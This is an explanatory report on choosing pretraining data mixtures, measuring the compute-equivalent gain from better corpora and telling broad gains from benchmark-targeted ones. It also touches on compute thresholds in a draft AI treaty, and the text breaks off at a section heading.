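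Xie and colleagues used two 280-million-parameter models to choose a mixture of The Pile's 22 sources for an 8-billion-parameter model. The share of Pile-CC, the general web portion, rose from 11 to 61 percent, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. The large model averaged 6.5 points higher on five tasks than one trained on The Pile's default mixture. It also matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, which the paper reports as a 2.6-fold speedup. Training the two small models took 8 percent as much compute as the full run of the large model. If the developer uses the mixture only once, including that compute reduces the speedup to about 2.2-fold.

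The new mixture also improved prediction on all 22 sources, including those whose share it reduced. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest sources need few examples, the hardest gain little from more, and extra text of medium difficulty helps with the other sources.

### Doubts about the speedup

The DoReMi paper itself gives some reasons for caution. On a second dataset, with only eight sources, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as weighting the sources equally, and it took a second round to match weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. The choice of proxy also mattered. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, the method favored a different web collection, OpenWebText, and the 8-billion-parameter model's speedup fell to slightly under 2x.

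The default mixture of The Pile was also easy to beat. Liu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on several mixtures of the 17 sources that were still available. The default mixture averaged 45.1 across 14 benchmarks, while DoReMi's weights and Pile-CC alone, which required no search, both averaged 46.8. Liu and colleagues had rescaled DoReMi's published weights to fit the remaining sources, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, much of DoReMi's gain over the default may have come from using more ordinary web text.

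*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared five existing methods for choosing a mixture against stratified sampling, which here means giving every source an equal share. The comparison covered six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a public corpus, and measured perplexity, another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. None of the five methods beat equal shares on all six combinations. DoReMi beat equal shares on three, but on a combination of web text, code and Wikipedia its perplexity was 6.9 points higher than the 41.6 for equal shares.

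The Aioli paper's explanation is that DoReMi adjusts each source's weight using only the loss on that source. Training on one source can also improve prediction on another, which DoReMi's update ignores. Aioli estimates these cross-effects during the main training run by briefly trying different mixtures. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average.

The comparison gives some reason to doubt DoReMi's reliability, but it doesn't refute the result on The Pile. The models had 160 million parameters, and most of them trained on only about 80 million tokens. They were scored on average perplexity with every source weighted equally, which probably favors giving each source an equal share of the training data. DoReMi instead tries to reduce the worst excess loss on any source.

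### Predicting the best mixture from many small runs

RegMix trains many tiny models, each on a different fixed mixture, instead of adjusting the mixture weights during one run. Liu and colleagues trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, then fitted a regression model that predicts the loss from the mixture proportions. This model can evaluate a million candidate mixtures in less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor. The team averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained the large model on the result.

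RegMix only requires mixtures to rank in the same order at both model sizes, so the tiny models can be bad and their losses can be far from the large model's. Liu and colleagues checked that the order held on the 64 larger models, which had a thousand times as many parameters as the tiny ones and trained on 25 times as many tokens. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.97, where 1 means the same order. They lacked the compute to repeat the test with 3-billion-parameter models. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models on up to 100 billion tokens, and RegMix's mixture beat the hand-set one on most tasks, but comparing two mixtures doesn't test whether the whole ranking holds.

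RegMix's mixture was 87 percent Pile-CC and averaged 47.3 on the 14 benchmarks, half a point more than Pile-CC alone. In a second evaluation, with five repetitions and somewhat different tasks, RegMix averaged 41.5 and Pile-CC 41.2, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. The advantage over web text alone is therefore small and could be partly chance. The gain over the hand-set mixture, which scored 39.5, is much clearer.

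Mixture scaling laws also start from small runs, but they assume a particular formula for how the loss depends on the proportions. The best-known law, from 2024, is called Data Mixing Laws. In the notation of Chen, Hu and colleagues, the loss on source i is

L_i = c_i + b_i × exp(−Σ_j A_ij × p_j)

Here p_j is the share of source j, and c_i is a floor that no mixture can get below. A_ij measures how much training on source j helps predict source i. The developer trains enough small models to estimate c_i and A_ij, then solves for the mixture with the lowest total loss.

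For example, if the loss on mathematics has c = 2 and b = 1, with A = 2 for mathematical text and 0.2 for web text, then a mixture of 10 percent mathematics and 90 percent web text has a loss on mathematics of 2.68. Raising the share of mathematics to 30 percent lowers this loss to 2.48, and raising it to 50 percent lowers it to 2.33. The second increase of 20 points helps less than the first, while the loss on web text keeps rising, so the best mixture is the one that balances these effects.

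Such a law can also extrapolate to larger models if the developer fits it at several sizes, but this takes many runs. *Chameleon* (2025), which proposes a method that needs only one proxy model, reports that Data Mixing Laws used 20 mixtures at four model sizes and estimates that this takes about a hundred times as much compute as its own method. Researchers have not agreed on the formula. Liu and colleagues found that the loss on most sources did not follow a simple curve as the source's share of the mixture changed. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes another formula. Its mixtures gave lower perplexity in all four test settings than those from RegMix and three earlier laws.

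### Three methods from 2026

CAMEL comes from Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. It is a scaling law in which the best mixture depends on the size of the model. They assume that a model divides its limited capacity among kinds of knowledge, and that this division changes as the model grows. The resulting formula is

L = C + Σ_i K_i / (w_i^α_i × M^β_i)

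where M is the model's size and w_i is the weight of knowledge type i in the mixture. Because the exponents differ between types, a larger model can call for different proportions. In their experiments, larger models needed more general knowledge text and less mathematics and code.

They applied the law to mid-training, a later phase of pretraining that uses a smaller amount of better text. The models were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They fitted the law on models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active) and tested it on one with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). The search took less than half the compute of earlier methods, and less than one full training pass of the target model. On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the model scored 53.2 percent, compared with 52.6 for the best earlier law and 49.6 for a human-designed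 mixture. The method had optimized the mixture for these benchmarks, but it also had the highest average on seven others.

DeMix reduces the compute needed to search for a data mixture by merging models. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start with one base model and train a separate copy on each of seven datasets, with general text making up half of each copy's training data. To estimate the effect of mixing 60 percent dataset A with 40 percent dataset B, they average the parameters of the two copies with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then run benchmarks on the result. Once the copies are trained, each new mixture takes very little compute to test. The method works as long as training changes the parameters only a little, which in their case was about 10 percent.

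The merged models had a rank correlation of 0.81 with 96 models trained on real mixtures, and the search used about 212 billion training tokens. Proxy models trained separately on each mixture needed 1,344 billion tokens to reach a correlation of 0.82.

The benchmark results are less clear. In the largest test, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the mixture that had done best on a smaller model was compared with equal shares. It raised the average score in mathematics from 18.5 to 29.7 percent and in code from 24.6 to 27.4, but lowered the average on general tasks from 62.1 to 60.8. Whether the model is better overall depends on how much weight mathematics and code get. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, DeMix was only slightly ahead of CLIMB, a method that trains proxy models in rounds and concentrates on promising mixtures. DeMix scored 1.4 points higher in code, 0.3 lower in mathematics,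 and the same on general tasks.

*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one proxy model. It draws equally from every source and multiplies each source's loss by a weight, which on average has the same effect on training as changing how often the source appears. The training algorithm can then adjust the weights. A source's weight goes up if a small parameter change that improves prediction on that source also improves prediction on a separate validation text, and goes down if the change makes the validation text harder to predict.

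Tan and colleagues' search took 1.3 GPU-hours, compared with 71.9 for CLIMB and 720.5 for RegMix. On 14 benchmarks, 1-billion-parameter models trained on the resulting mixtures averaged 48.2 percent with their method, 47.5 percent with CLIMB and 47.2 percent with RegMix. Tan and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model, but only in fine-tuning after pretraining. From their experience in industry, they warn against relying on proxy models smaller than 500 million parameters because the resulting mixtures are noisy, although the proxies in their own pretraining experiments had about 1 million parameters.

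| Method | Search cost | Largest pretraining test | Result at equal training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 8% of the main run | 8 billion parameters | 6.5 points above The Pile's default |
| RegMix | About 2% of a 1-billion-parameter run | 7 billion | At 1 billion: 2.2 points above the default, 0.5 above web text alone |
| CAMEL | Under half that of earlier methods | 55 billion (1.2 billion active) | 0.6 points above the best earlier law, 3.6 above a human-designed mixture |
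| DeMix | 212 billion tokens instead of 1,344 billion | 8 billion | Compared with equal shares: mathematics +11.2, code +2.8, general tasks −1.2 |
| FastMix | 1.3 GPU-hours instead of 71.9 or 720.5 | 1 billion | 0.7 points above CLIMB, 1.0 above RegMix |

### A cheaper search and a better model

Papers on mixtures often use words like "efficient" and "faster" to mean either that a good mixture takes less compute to find, or that the mixture itself is better and gives a more capable model for the same training compute. FastMix's search is about 550 times faster than RegMix's, but the resulting model is only 1.0 point better. DoReMi's factor of 2.6 refers to training the main model, not to the search.

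Suppose a developer has 10^22 FLOP for a final training run, and an existing method uses 8 × 10^20 FLOP to find a mixture with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2. If a new method finds the same mixture with 8 × 10^18 FLOP, the developer saves compute equal to almost 8 percent of the final run, but the final model is the same and the gain is still 1.2. If the new method instead finds a mixture with a gain of 1.3, the final run produces a model as good as one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on the default mixture.

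The search matters to the developer's total costs, but it only has to be done once. A finished mixture is a short list of percentages, so anyone with the same sources can reuse a published one for free. A compute cap on individual runs would hardly affect the search. Each of RegMix's 512 small runs took about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, less than a millionth of the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. FLOP counts can also understate the GPU time a search needs. RegMix's search takes few operations, but Tan and colleagues measured it at hundreds of GPU-hours, probably because such tiny models leave most of a chip idle.

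A search that takes less compute still speeds up research. A laboratory can run many searches with the compute that one used to take, so it can test new sources, new ways of grouping text and new goals. Some of these tests may lead to better mixtures, though with diminishing returns. When Li, Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of merged models from 112 to 224, the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model's average rank in their comparison improved from 25.7 to 24.0. Doubling the number again worsened the rank to 27.7, although at 8 billion parameters the largest search did best.

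The website's version of Article VIII would restrict work on a faster search, because a faster search makes AI development more efficient. The report's narrower version probably would not, because the search was already a small part of a large project, and even a 550-fold cut to it would not reduce the total by much.

The 2026 papers report the second kind of saving in benchmark points, which a reviewer would have to convert into compute. If the baseline is the best earlier law, the reviewer should convert CAMEL's 0.6-point gain over that law, not its 3.6-point gain over the human-designed mixture.

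### Filters change the mixture too

A quality filter also changes the mixture, even if nobody sets any proportions. Suppose science makes up 10 percent of a web crawl, and a filter keeps 30 percent of the science text and 8 percent of everything else. Out of every 100 tokens, it keeps 3 of science and 7.2 of other text, so science makes up 29 percent of the filtered data. A developer could have reached the same share without a quality filter by sampling science more often.

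Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much of a filter's gain comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They trained small classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles, then sampled unfiltered text to match the proportions in a filtered corpus. For FineWeb-Edu, this kept up to 84 percent of the filter's benefit, so most of the gain in that test came from choosing certain kinds of pages rather than the better pages of each kind. Matching the DCLM filter's proportions worked considerably less well, so that filter must select for something beyond topic and format.

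They also used a version of RegMix to optimize the topic and format mixture directly, then combined it with each filter. All the models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 29 billion tokens. The scores are averages over nine tasks:

| Data | Without mixture optimization | With mixture optimization | Added by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text with basic cleaning | 51.6 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 56.2 | 2.0 |
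| DCLM filter | 55.1 | 56.1 | 1.0 |

Filtering and mixing together improved scores by less than the sum of their separate gains. FineWeb-Edu with mixing scored 1.0 point below the 57.2 that this sum would give, and DCLM with mixing scored 2.0 points below the equivalent 58.1. A reviewer who added the separately reported gains of a filter and a mixture method would therefore overestimate the effect of using both. The measured gain from each technique also depends on which is applied first. Mixing adds 3.0 points if it comes first, but only 1.0 if the developer already uses the DCLM filter.

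Wettig and colleagues chose the mixture in this experiment to improve scores on two of the nine tasks, MMLU and HellaSwag. When they added it to FineWeb-Edu, the HellaSwag score rose by 6.5 points, about a third of the total gain over the nine tasks, while MMLU barely changed. The FineWeb-Edu filter alone had lowered the HellaSwag score below that for unfiltered text, so part of the rise made up for that loss.

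How the developer divides the text into groups can matter more than the method used to weight them. In *Topic Over Source* (2025), RegMix raised the average score by 0.4 points when it weighted whole sources and by 0.9 when it weighted topics. A simple rule for weighting topics did better than either. One likely reason topics work better is that a source such as Common Crawl contains both useful and useless topics, and raising its share adds more of both.

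Some developers now combine filtering and mixing in one procedure. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an optimized web mixture with much more science and technology than the crawl contains. *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixing framework and its use at scale for these models. Within each topic, the developers use quality scores to help decide whether a page appears and how often. They repeat better pages more often, up to seven times, instead of keeping everything above one cutoff equally.

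## How to measure the gain in compute

Three points on one benchmark can take more compute to gain than six points on another, so a reviewer can't tell from higher scores alone how much compute a better corpus saves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to put such results on one scale. They applied it to techniques that improve a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to use a calculator, but it also works for training data.

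### Turning scores into compute

Adapted to a change of corpus, the definition has four steps:

1. Train a model on the old corpus with compute C and measure its score.
2. Train another on the new corpus, also with compute C, and measure its score, s.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model trained on the old corpus would reach s.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step takes more than one model, because the developer has to know how fast scores rise with compute on the old corpus. The usual approach is to train a series of models on each corpus at several budgets and fit a curve of score against compute. If C_old(s) and C_new(s) are the amounts of compute the two corpora need to reach a score s, then

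gain(s) = C_old(s) / C_new(s)

Only the data should differ between the two series. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects, lists what to hold constant: the architecture, tokenizer, optimizer, other training settings, code, numerical precision and evaluation. The proposal aims to isolate a "data-only" gain because the size of that gain affects plans to restrict AI research.

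Suppose a developer gets these scores:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 30 | 32 |
| 10^18 | 35 | 38 |
| 10^19 | 40 | 44 |

With 10^18 FLOP, training on the new corpus gives a score of 38, and training on the old corpus gives 35. Scores on the old corpus rise by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so reaching 38 on it would take 10^18.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^18. The new corpus therefore gives about a fourfold gain in compute.

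The developer could also start from the old corpus's score of 35 at 10^18 FLOP. The new corpus needs 10^17.5 FLOP to match it, so the gain by this definition is only 3.2. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions valid and point out that they give different results whenever the gain changes with scale. Here the gain rises from 2.5 at a score of 32 to 4.6 at a score of 40, because the new corpus has the steeper curve.

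Small errors in the score cause large errors in the estimated gain. If the score rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, an error of one point changes the estimate by a factor of 1.6. A filter with a true gain of 1.3 would raise the score by less than 0.6 points. If runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of half a point, the developer would need about seven runs on each corpus before a difference that small exceeded twice its standard error. Fitting a curve to scores from several compute budgets helps because every run then contributes to the estimate.

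### Why the loss on the training corpus won't do

Researchers who study architectures and optimizers usually avoid much of this noise by measuring loss instead of test scores. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for example, changes one component of a training recipe at a time and measures the compute needed to reach a fixed validation loss. Most of the changes it tests have a gain below 2, and their combined gain is under 10. The comparison is fair because all the models predict the same text.

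When the training corpus changes, a model's loss on its own corpus is no longer a reliable measure of improvement. Suppose half the tokens in an unfiltered corpus are website menu text that the model predicts perfectly, and its average loss on the remaining prose is 3. Its loss on the whole corpus is 1.5. A filter then removes the menus, so the model trains on twice as much prose with the same compute, and its loss on prose falls to 2.9. The model has improved, but the loss on its own corpus has risen from 1.5 to 2.9.

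A developer can avoid this by testing all models on one fixed text that none of them trained on. OpenAI tracks its models this way, and *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a metric for comparing developers. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's published figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and the fixed text comes from the company's own codebase. A fixed text makes the numbers comparable, but it favors training data that resembles it. A developer who added more code to the training data would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's text, even if the model got no better at anything else.

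The choice of evaluation text can also change which filter looks best. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web corpus and measured their loss on many kinds of text, from emails to court opinions. They then used the parameters of the fitted loss curves to rank the 14 versions made by filtering. Rankings based on different texts had an average correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

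With benchmarks, researchers don't have to pick a reference text, but accuracy is a crude measure. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 20 to 30 percent but a wrong answer still has a higher probability, its accuracy stays the same. Some researchers therefore also measure the loss on the correct answers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this for models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, and so do Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. This makes the curves smoother, but the choice of questions matters just as much.

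All these measures apply to the model right after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A gain measured on pretrained models may grow or shrink after that stage.

### Six years of data against six years of recipes

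Older estimates of progress mostly did not separate the effects of data and algorithms, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggested that better data might account for most of the total. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the two separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other settings) and a public corpus to represent what was openly known at the time. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb.

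They then trained combinations of recipes and corpora with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, counting compute as 6 × N × D. They tried several learning rates and repeated runs with different random seeds. Since the corpora differed, they compared the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy tests of mostly multiple-choice questions. They computed error bars with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the answer to see how much it varies.

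| What changed | Gain per year | Gain from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | About 15, compounding the yearly figure |

The data gain at 10^19 FLOP was therefore 3.24 times the recipe gain. Most of the data gain probably comes from the content of the newer corpora rather than their larger size. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has enough text for that without repetition.

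Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on recipes mattered less. Much of that work went into keeping large runs stable and fitting them into memory, which made more compute usable but would hardly show up in small models. They also suspect that larger models gain less from careful data selection, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. The largest compute budget they tested is 1/1,000 of the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty and 1/100,000 of its cap. They did not investigate how well synthetic data can extend a corpus.

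### The joint gain is much smaller than the product

The joint gain from data and recipes is 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. Most of this threefold gap presumably arises because a better recipe and a better corpus help the model with the same questions.

The gain from new data depends on which recipe a developer already uses. For a developer with a 2025 recipe, which already provides a factor of 3.7, switching from 2019 to 2025 data adds a factor of about 4 (15 / 3.7). If the data changes first, it brings a factor of 12, and the new recipe then adds a factor of 1.25. The factor of 4 is calculated from Patel and Han's figures rather than reported by them, and it assumes that both separate gains start from the 2019 combination.

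The estimate of data's later contribution is also rough, because an error in a yearly rate compounds six times. A joint rate of 1.50 instead of 1.57 would reduce the contribution to 3.1, and a rate of 1.65 would raise it to 5.5. Both values are still well below 12.

The order of the steps is arbitrary. A Shapley decomposition, which the Manifund proposal plans to use, handles this by averaging over the possible orders. For these figures, averaging on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of about 7 for data and about 2.2 for recipes, which multiply to 15. This is a sensible way to divide the credit for past progress, but the factor of 4, or about 1.26 a year, is the right figure for a reviewer who wants to know what better data does for current models.

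Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because a model that adds a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variance in the scores, but this is a weak test of independence. For example, the four combinations of 2019 and 2025 versions have gains of 1 (both old), 3.7 and 12 (one new), and 15 (both new). If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, an additive model would explain about 94 percent of the variance in those four scores, even though multiplying the separate gains would overstate the combined gain threefold.

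Davidson and colleagues had suspected that the combined gain from improvements aimed at the same task would be less than the product of their separate gains, but they lacked the data to check. Wettig and colleagues' experiment with data filters and mixtures showed this pattern.

### Why The Pile scored below OpenWebText

In one exception to the trend, models trained on The Pile scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText, so The Pile's gain on this measure was below 1.

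The likely reason is that the tests cover little of what The Pile added. For variety, The Pile gives large shares to scientific papers, code, patents and legal text, and less than a fifth of it is ordinary web pages from Common Crawl. OpenWebText consists almost entirely of pages that people found worth recommending, which probably prepare a model better for everyday and school-level questions. When a small model trains on only a few billion tokens, each patent it trains on leaves less room for such pages. Liu and colleagues' mixture experiments support this explanation, since their models did better on general benchmarks when trained on The Pile's web portion alone.

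This result doesn't show that The Pile is a bad corpus, because a model trained on it may well be better at code or at reading papers, which OLMES hardly measures. A yearly rate can also depend heavily on the starting point. If Patel and Han had used The Pile as their baseline, they would have found a data gain above 12 over a shorter period.

### How a measurement goes wrong

A weak baseline inflates the measured gain. Patel and Han's factor of 12 compares Ultra-FineWeb with a corpus from 2019, which is appropriate for measuring six years of progress but not for judging a new filter. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues made a much narrower comparison by training the same series of models on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu. They projected that models trained on FineWeb would need 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute to reach GPT-3's scores on the 22 CORE tests. That ratio is closer to what one classifier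 contributes, though FineWeb uses no classifier and is still a weaker baseline than the best filtered corpus.

Comparisons between finished models are even less informative about data. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide the training cost of Llama 3.1 405B by that of DeepSeek-V3, which performs at least as well, and get a roughly 11-fold gain. They acknowledge that their method can't account for differences in training data. The models also differ in architecture and in the chips they trained on, so the ratio doesn't show how much the data contributed.

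Learning rates can distort a comparison in either direction. The best learning rate depends on the size of the model and can depend on the change being tested. Comparing architectures, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found that a modified network beat the standard one by 0.022 in loss when each had its own tuned settings, but by only 0.014 when it used the standard network's settings. When they kept the learning rate constant as the models grew, the standard network suffered most, which made the modified versions look better than they were. With a new corpus, the concern is that a developer will tune the settings carefully on the new data but reuse old settings for the baseline, which could exaggerate the gain.

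The split between parameters and tokens raises a similar problem. Davidson and colleagues estimated one gain by comparing PaLM models with 8 billion and 540 billion parameters. The larger model had trained on too little text for its size, so the extra compute improved it less than it should have, and the estimated gain was too high. The same happens if a developer fixes the model's size and trains on the old corpus for more steps until the model matches one trained on the new corpus. Part of the measured gain then comes from dividing the baseline's compute poorly between parameters and tokens.

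Extrapolated curves have produced some of the least credible figures. Ardalani and colleagues report that exact deduplication, which removed 17 percent of their text, saves a factor of 100 in compute. Their largest models had 8 billion parameters and trained on at most 200 billion tokens, or about 10^22 FLOP, but the fitted curves behind the comparison run to 10^35, so the factor of 100 is not a measurement. The reported savings are also inconsistent. Removing near-duplicates reportedly needs a tenth of the compute of exact deduplication, which implies a factor of 1,000 over no deduplication, but the paper reports 300. Ratios like these can disagree if the researchers read them off the curves at different losses. The experiments do suggest that deduplication helps by more than the reduction in text.

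A gain of 12 at 10^19 FLOP also involves some extrapolation under Davidson and colleagues' original definition. It means that a model trained on the 2019 data would need 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to match one trained on the new data with 10^19, and Patel and Han's largest runs stopped at 10^19. Under the alternative definition, a model trained on the new data would match the old data's best score with about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, which is within the tested range.

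An extrapolated curve is more trustworthy when someone has checked it against a larger run. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained one model on FineWeb-Edu with about eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit. Their curve predicted a CORE score of 38.4, and the model scored 38.7. This supports extending the FineWeb-Edu curve that far, but it is weaker evidence for extending the FineWeb curve, which they also had to do to get the factor of 1.5 to 1.6.

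A compute gain measured at one score on one test can be almost meaningless. Google made Minerva, a mathematical model, by training PaLM further on scientific papers that had been cleaned without removing their formulas. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from this data at a factor of about 5 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 1,700 on MATH (harder competition problems). When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the estimate for MATH rose to 1.2 million.

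They regard some of these values as implausible and blame the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Under that assumption, if the new data adds d points and each tenfold increase in compute adds b points with the old data, the estimated gain is 10^(d/b). An improvement of 8 points therefore gives a gain of about 40 when b is 5 and almost 1,600 when b is 2.5. An enormous gain may mean only that more compute barely raises scores on that test. It can also mean that the developer picked the test because the method does unusually well on it, or chose the training text to resemble it.

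Finally, developers often leave out the compute they used to prepare the data. Let K be the compute for building the classifier, scoring the corpus and testing alternatives, and n the number of training runs that reuse the result. The net gain is

C_old / (C_new + K/n)

Suppose a filter lets a run of 10^22 FLOP match an unfiltered run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If preparing the data takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP and the developer uses it for only one run, the gain falls from 1.3 to 1.08. If the developer uses it for ten runs of that size, the gain is 1.27.

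A paper should report both the net and the gross gain. The net figure is the right one for a developer's budget, but the gross figure is right for a cap like MIRI's, which doesn't count the compute spent on filtering.

### What a report of a gain should state

A reviewer can use a claimed gain if the developer states:

1. **The baseline.** This should include the best public corpus available at the time, as well as the unfiltered text.
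2. **What else changed.** Any difference in the recipe, tokenizer or tests makes the result something other than a data gain.
3. **The runs.** For each budget, the developer gives the number of parameters and tokens, and says whether either corpus had to repeat.
4. **The tuning.** Both corpora should get the same effort in choosing learning rates, at more than one budget.
5. **The scores on every test.** An average can hide a gain that comes from two tests out of ten. The developer should also say which tests influenced the choice of data.
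6. **The gain at several scores,** with a note on whether it means extra compute for the old data or compute saved with the new.
7. **The tested range.** Any figure beyond the largest run needs a label, and preferably a larger run that the developer left out of the fit and then compared with the prediction.
8. **An error range for the gain itself.** Error bars on the scores alone look reassuringly small.
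9. **The compute used for curation,** including searches and rejected candidates, and the number of training runs that share it.
10. **The gain on top of current methods.** The developer should measure the new data with a current recipe and with the filters and mixtures that others already use, because separately measured gains overlap.

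## How to tell a general gain from one aimed at benchmarks

Even a carefully measured compute-equivalent gain can show only that the new corpus suits the chosen tests. Suppose two filters each halve the compute a model needs to reach a given score on ten benchmarks. The first may have made the model better at most things people would ask of it, while the second may only have selected text that resembles the benchmarks. Both have a gain of 2, but there is much more reason for an agreement about AI capabilities to restrict the first.

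### Every filter has a target

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a paper from Apple, claims that every data selection method has a target, even if its developers never chose one. The target usually comes from repeated testing. A developer trains a model on filtered data, checks its benchmark scores, adjusts the filter and repeats. After enough rounds, the surviving filter suits those benchmarks. Li and colleagues chose the examples of good text for the DCLM classifier in roughly this way.

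To see what happens when developers set the target openly, the Apple researchers built a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). It works as follows:

1. Collect example questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, which are practice material separate from the questions used for scoring. Convert each example into a list of numbers with an embedding model.
2. Do the same for a random sample of 10 million web pages, less than 0.1 percent of the pool.
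3. For each of the more than 14,000 examples, rank the sampled pages from most to least similar.
4. Score each page by the best rank it got from any example.
5. Train a fastText classifier to tell the top tenth of the sample from the rest, apply it to the whole pool, and keep the highest-scoring 10 percent of the tokens.

BETR ranks a page highly if it is very close to one benchmark example, even if it is far from the rest. A page about photosynthesis that ranks 50th for one biology question and near the bottom for all the others would rank above a magazine article that ranks around 100,000th for every question. To reach the top tenth, a page had to be among the 200 or so closest to some example. Favoring pages that were fairly close to many examples instead lowered the model's average score from 62.2 to 58.2. Even the best-ranked pages resembled their closest example only moderately, so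 BETR mostly finds related material rather than copies of the questions.

In both settings, the researchers scored their models on the same ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of physical common sense). In one setting, these ten were also the targets. In the other, the targets were 39 different tests, ranging from law school admission questions to the morals of fables, and the researchers did not adjust the method after seeing the scores.

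### Gains on the targeted tests and on others

The comparison took over 500 models, trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. When the targets were the ten scored tests, BETR had a compute gain of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered text. The figure of 2.1 combines results from two pools of web text, 1.8 on DCLM's own pool and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. On DCLM's pool, the gains over unfiltered text were:

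| Selection method | Ten-test average | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 2.6 | 10.2 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 other tests | 3.1 | 13.5 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| BETR aimed at the ten scored tests | 4.7 | 17.9 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 9.7 |

The gain on a benchmark can depend heavily on whether the filter targeted it. On PIQA, the gain was 9.7 when PIQA was among the targets and 0.5 when it was not. A gain of 0.5 means that training on the filtered text took twice as much compute as training on unfiltered text to reach the same score.

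However, aiming at benchmarks does not always make a gain narrow. With the 39 other tests as targets, BETR gained 3.1 on ten tests it had not aimed at, slightly more than the DCLM classifier did. The gain seems to come from the variety of targets. When the researchers added the 39 tests one group at a time, scores on the ten tests did not change between one target and five, but rose steadily as more were added.

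Aiming at the ten scored tests had a cost elsewhere. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and scored them on both groups of tests:

| Selection from DCLM's pool | Ten common tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten common tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |

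The selection with the best score on the ten common tests was no better than unfiltered text on the other 39. Scores for symbolic problem solving, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, fell from 22.5 to 20.8. In the Nemotron-CC pool, however, selecting data for the ten tests raised the average on the other 39 from 45.0 to 48.5, though the DCLM classifier, an ordinary quality filter, raised it to 50.4.

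A reviewer could not have predicted which models would perform alike by comparing the pages selected to train them. The selections made by the DCLM classifier and the version of BETR aimed at 39 tests overlapped by only 32 percent, yet the resulting models scored almost the same on both groups of tests. The two versions of BETR shared more of their pages, 47 percent, but produced models with clearly different strengths.

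### What ordinary quality classifiers select for

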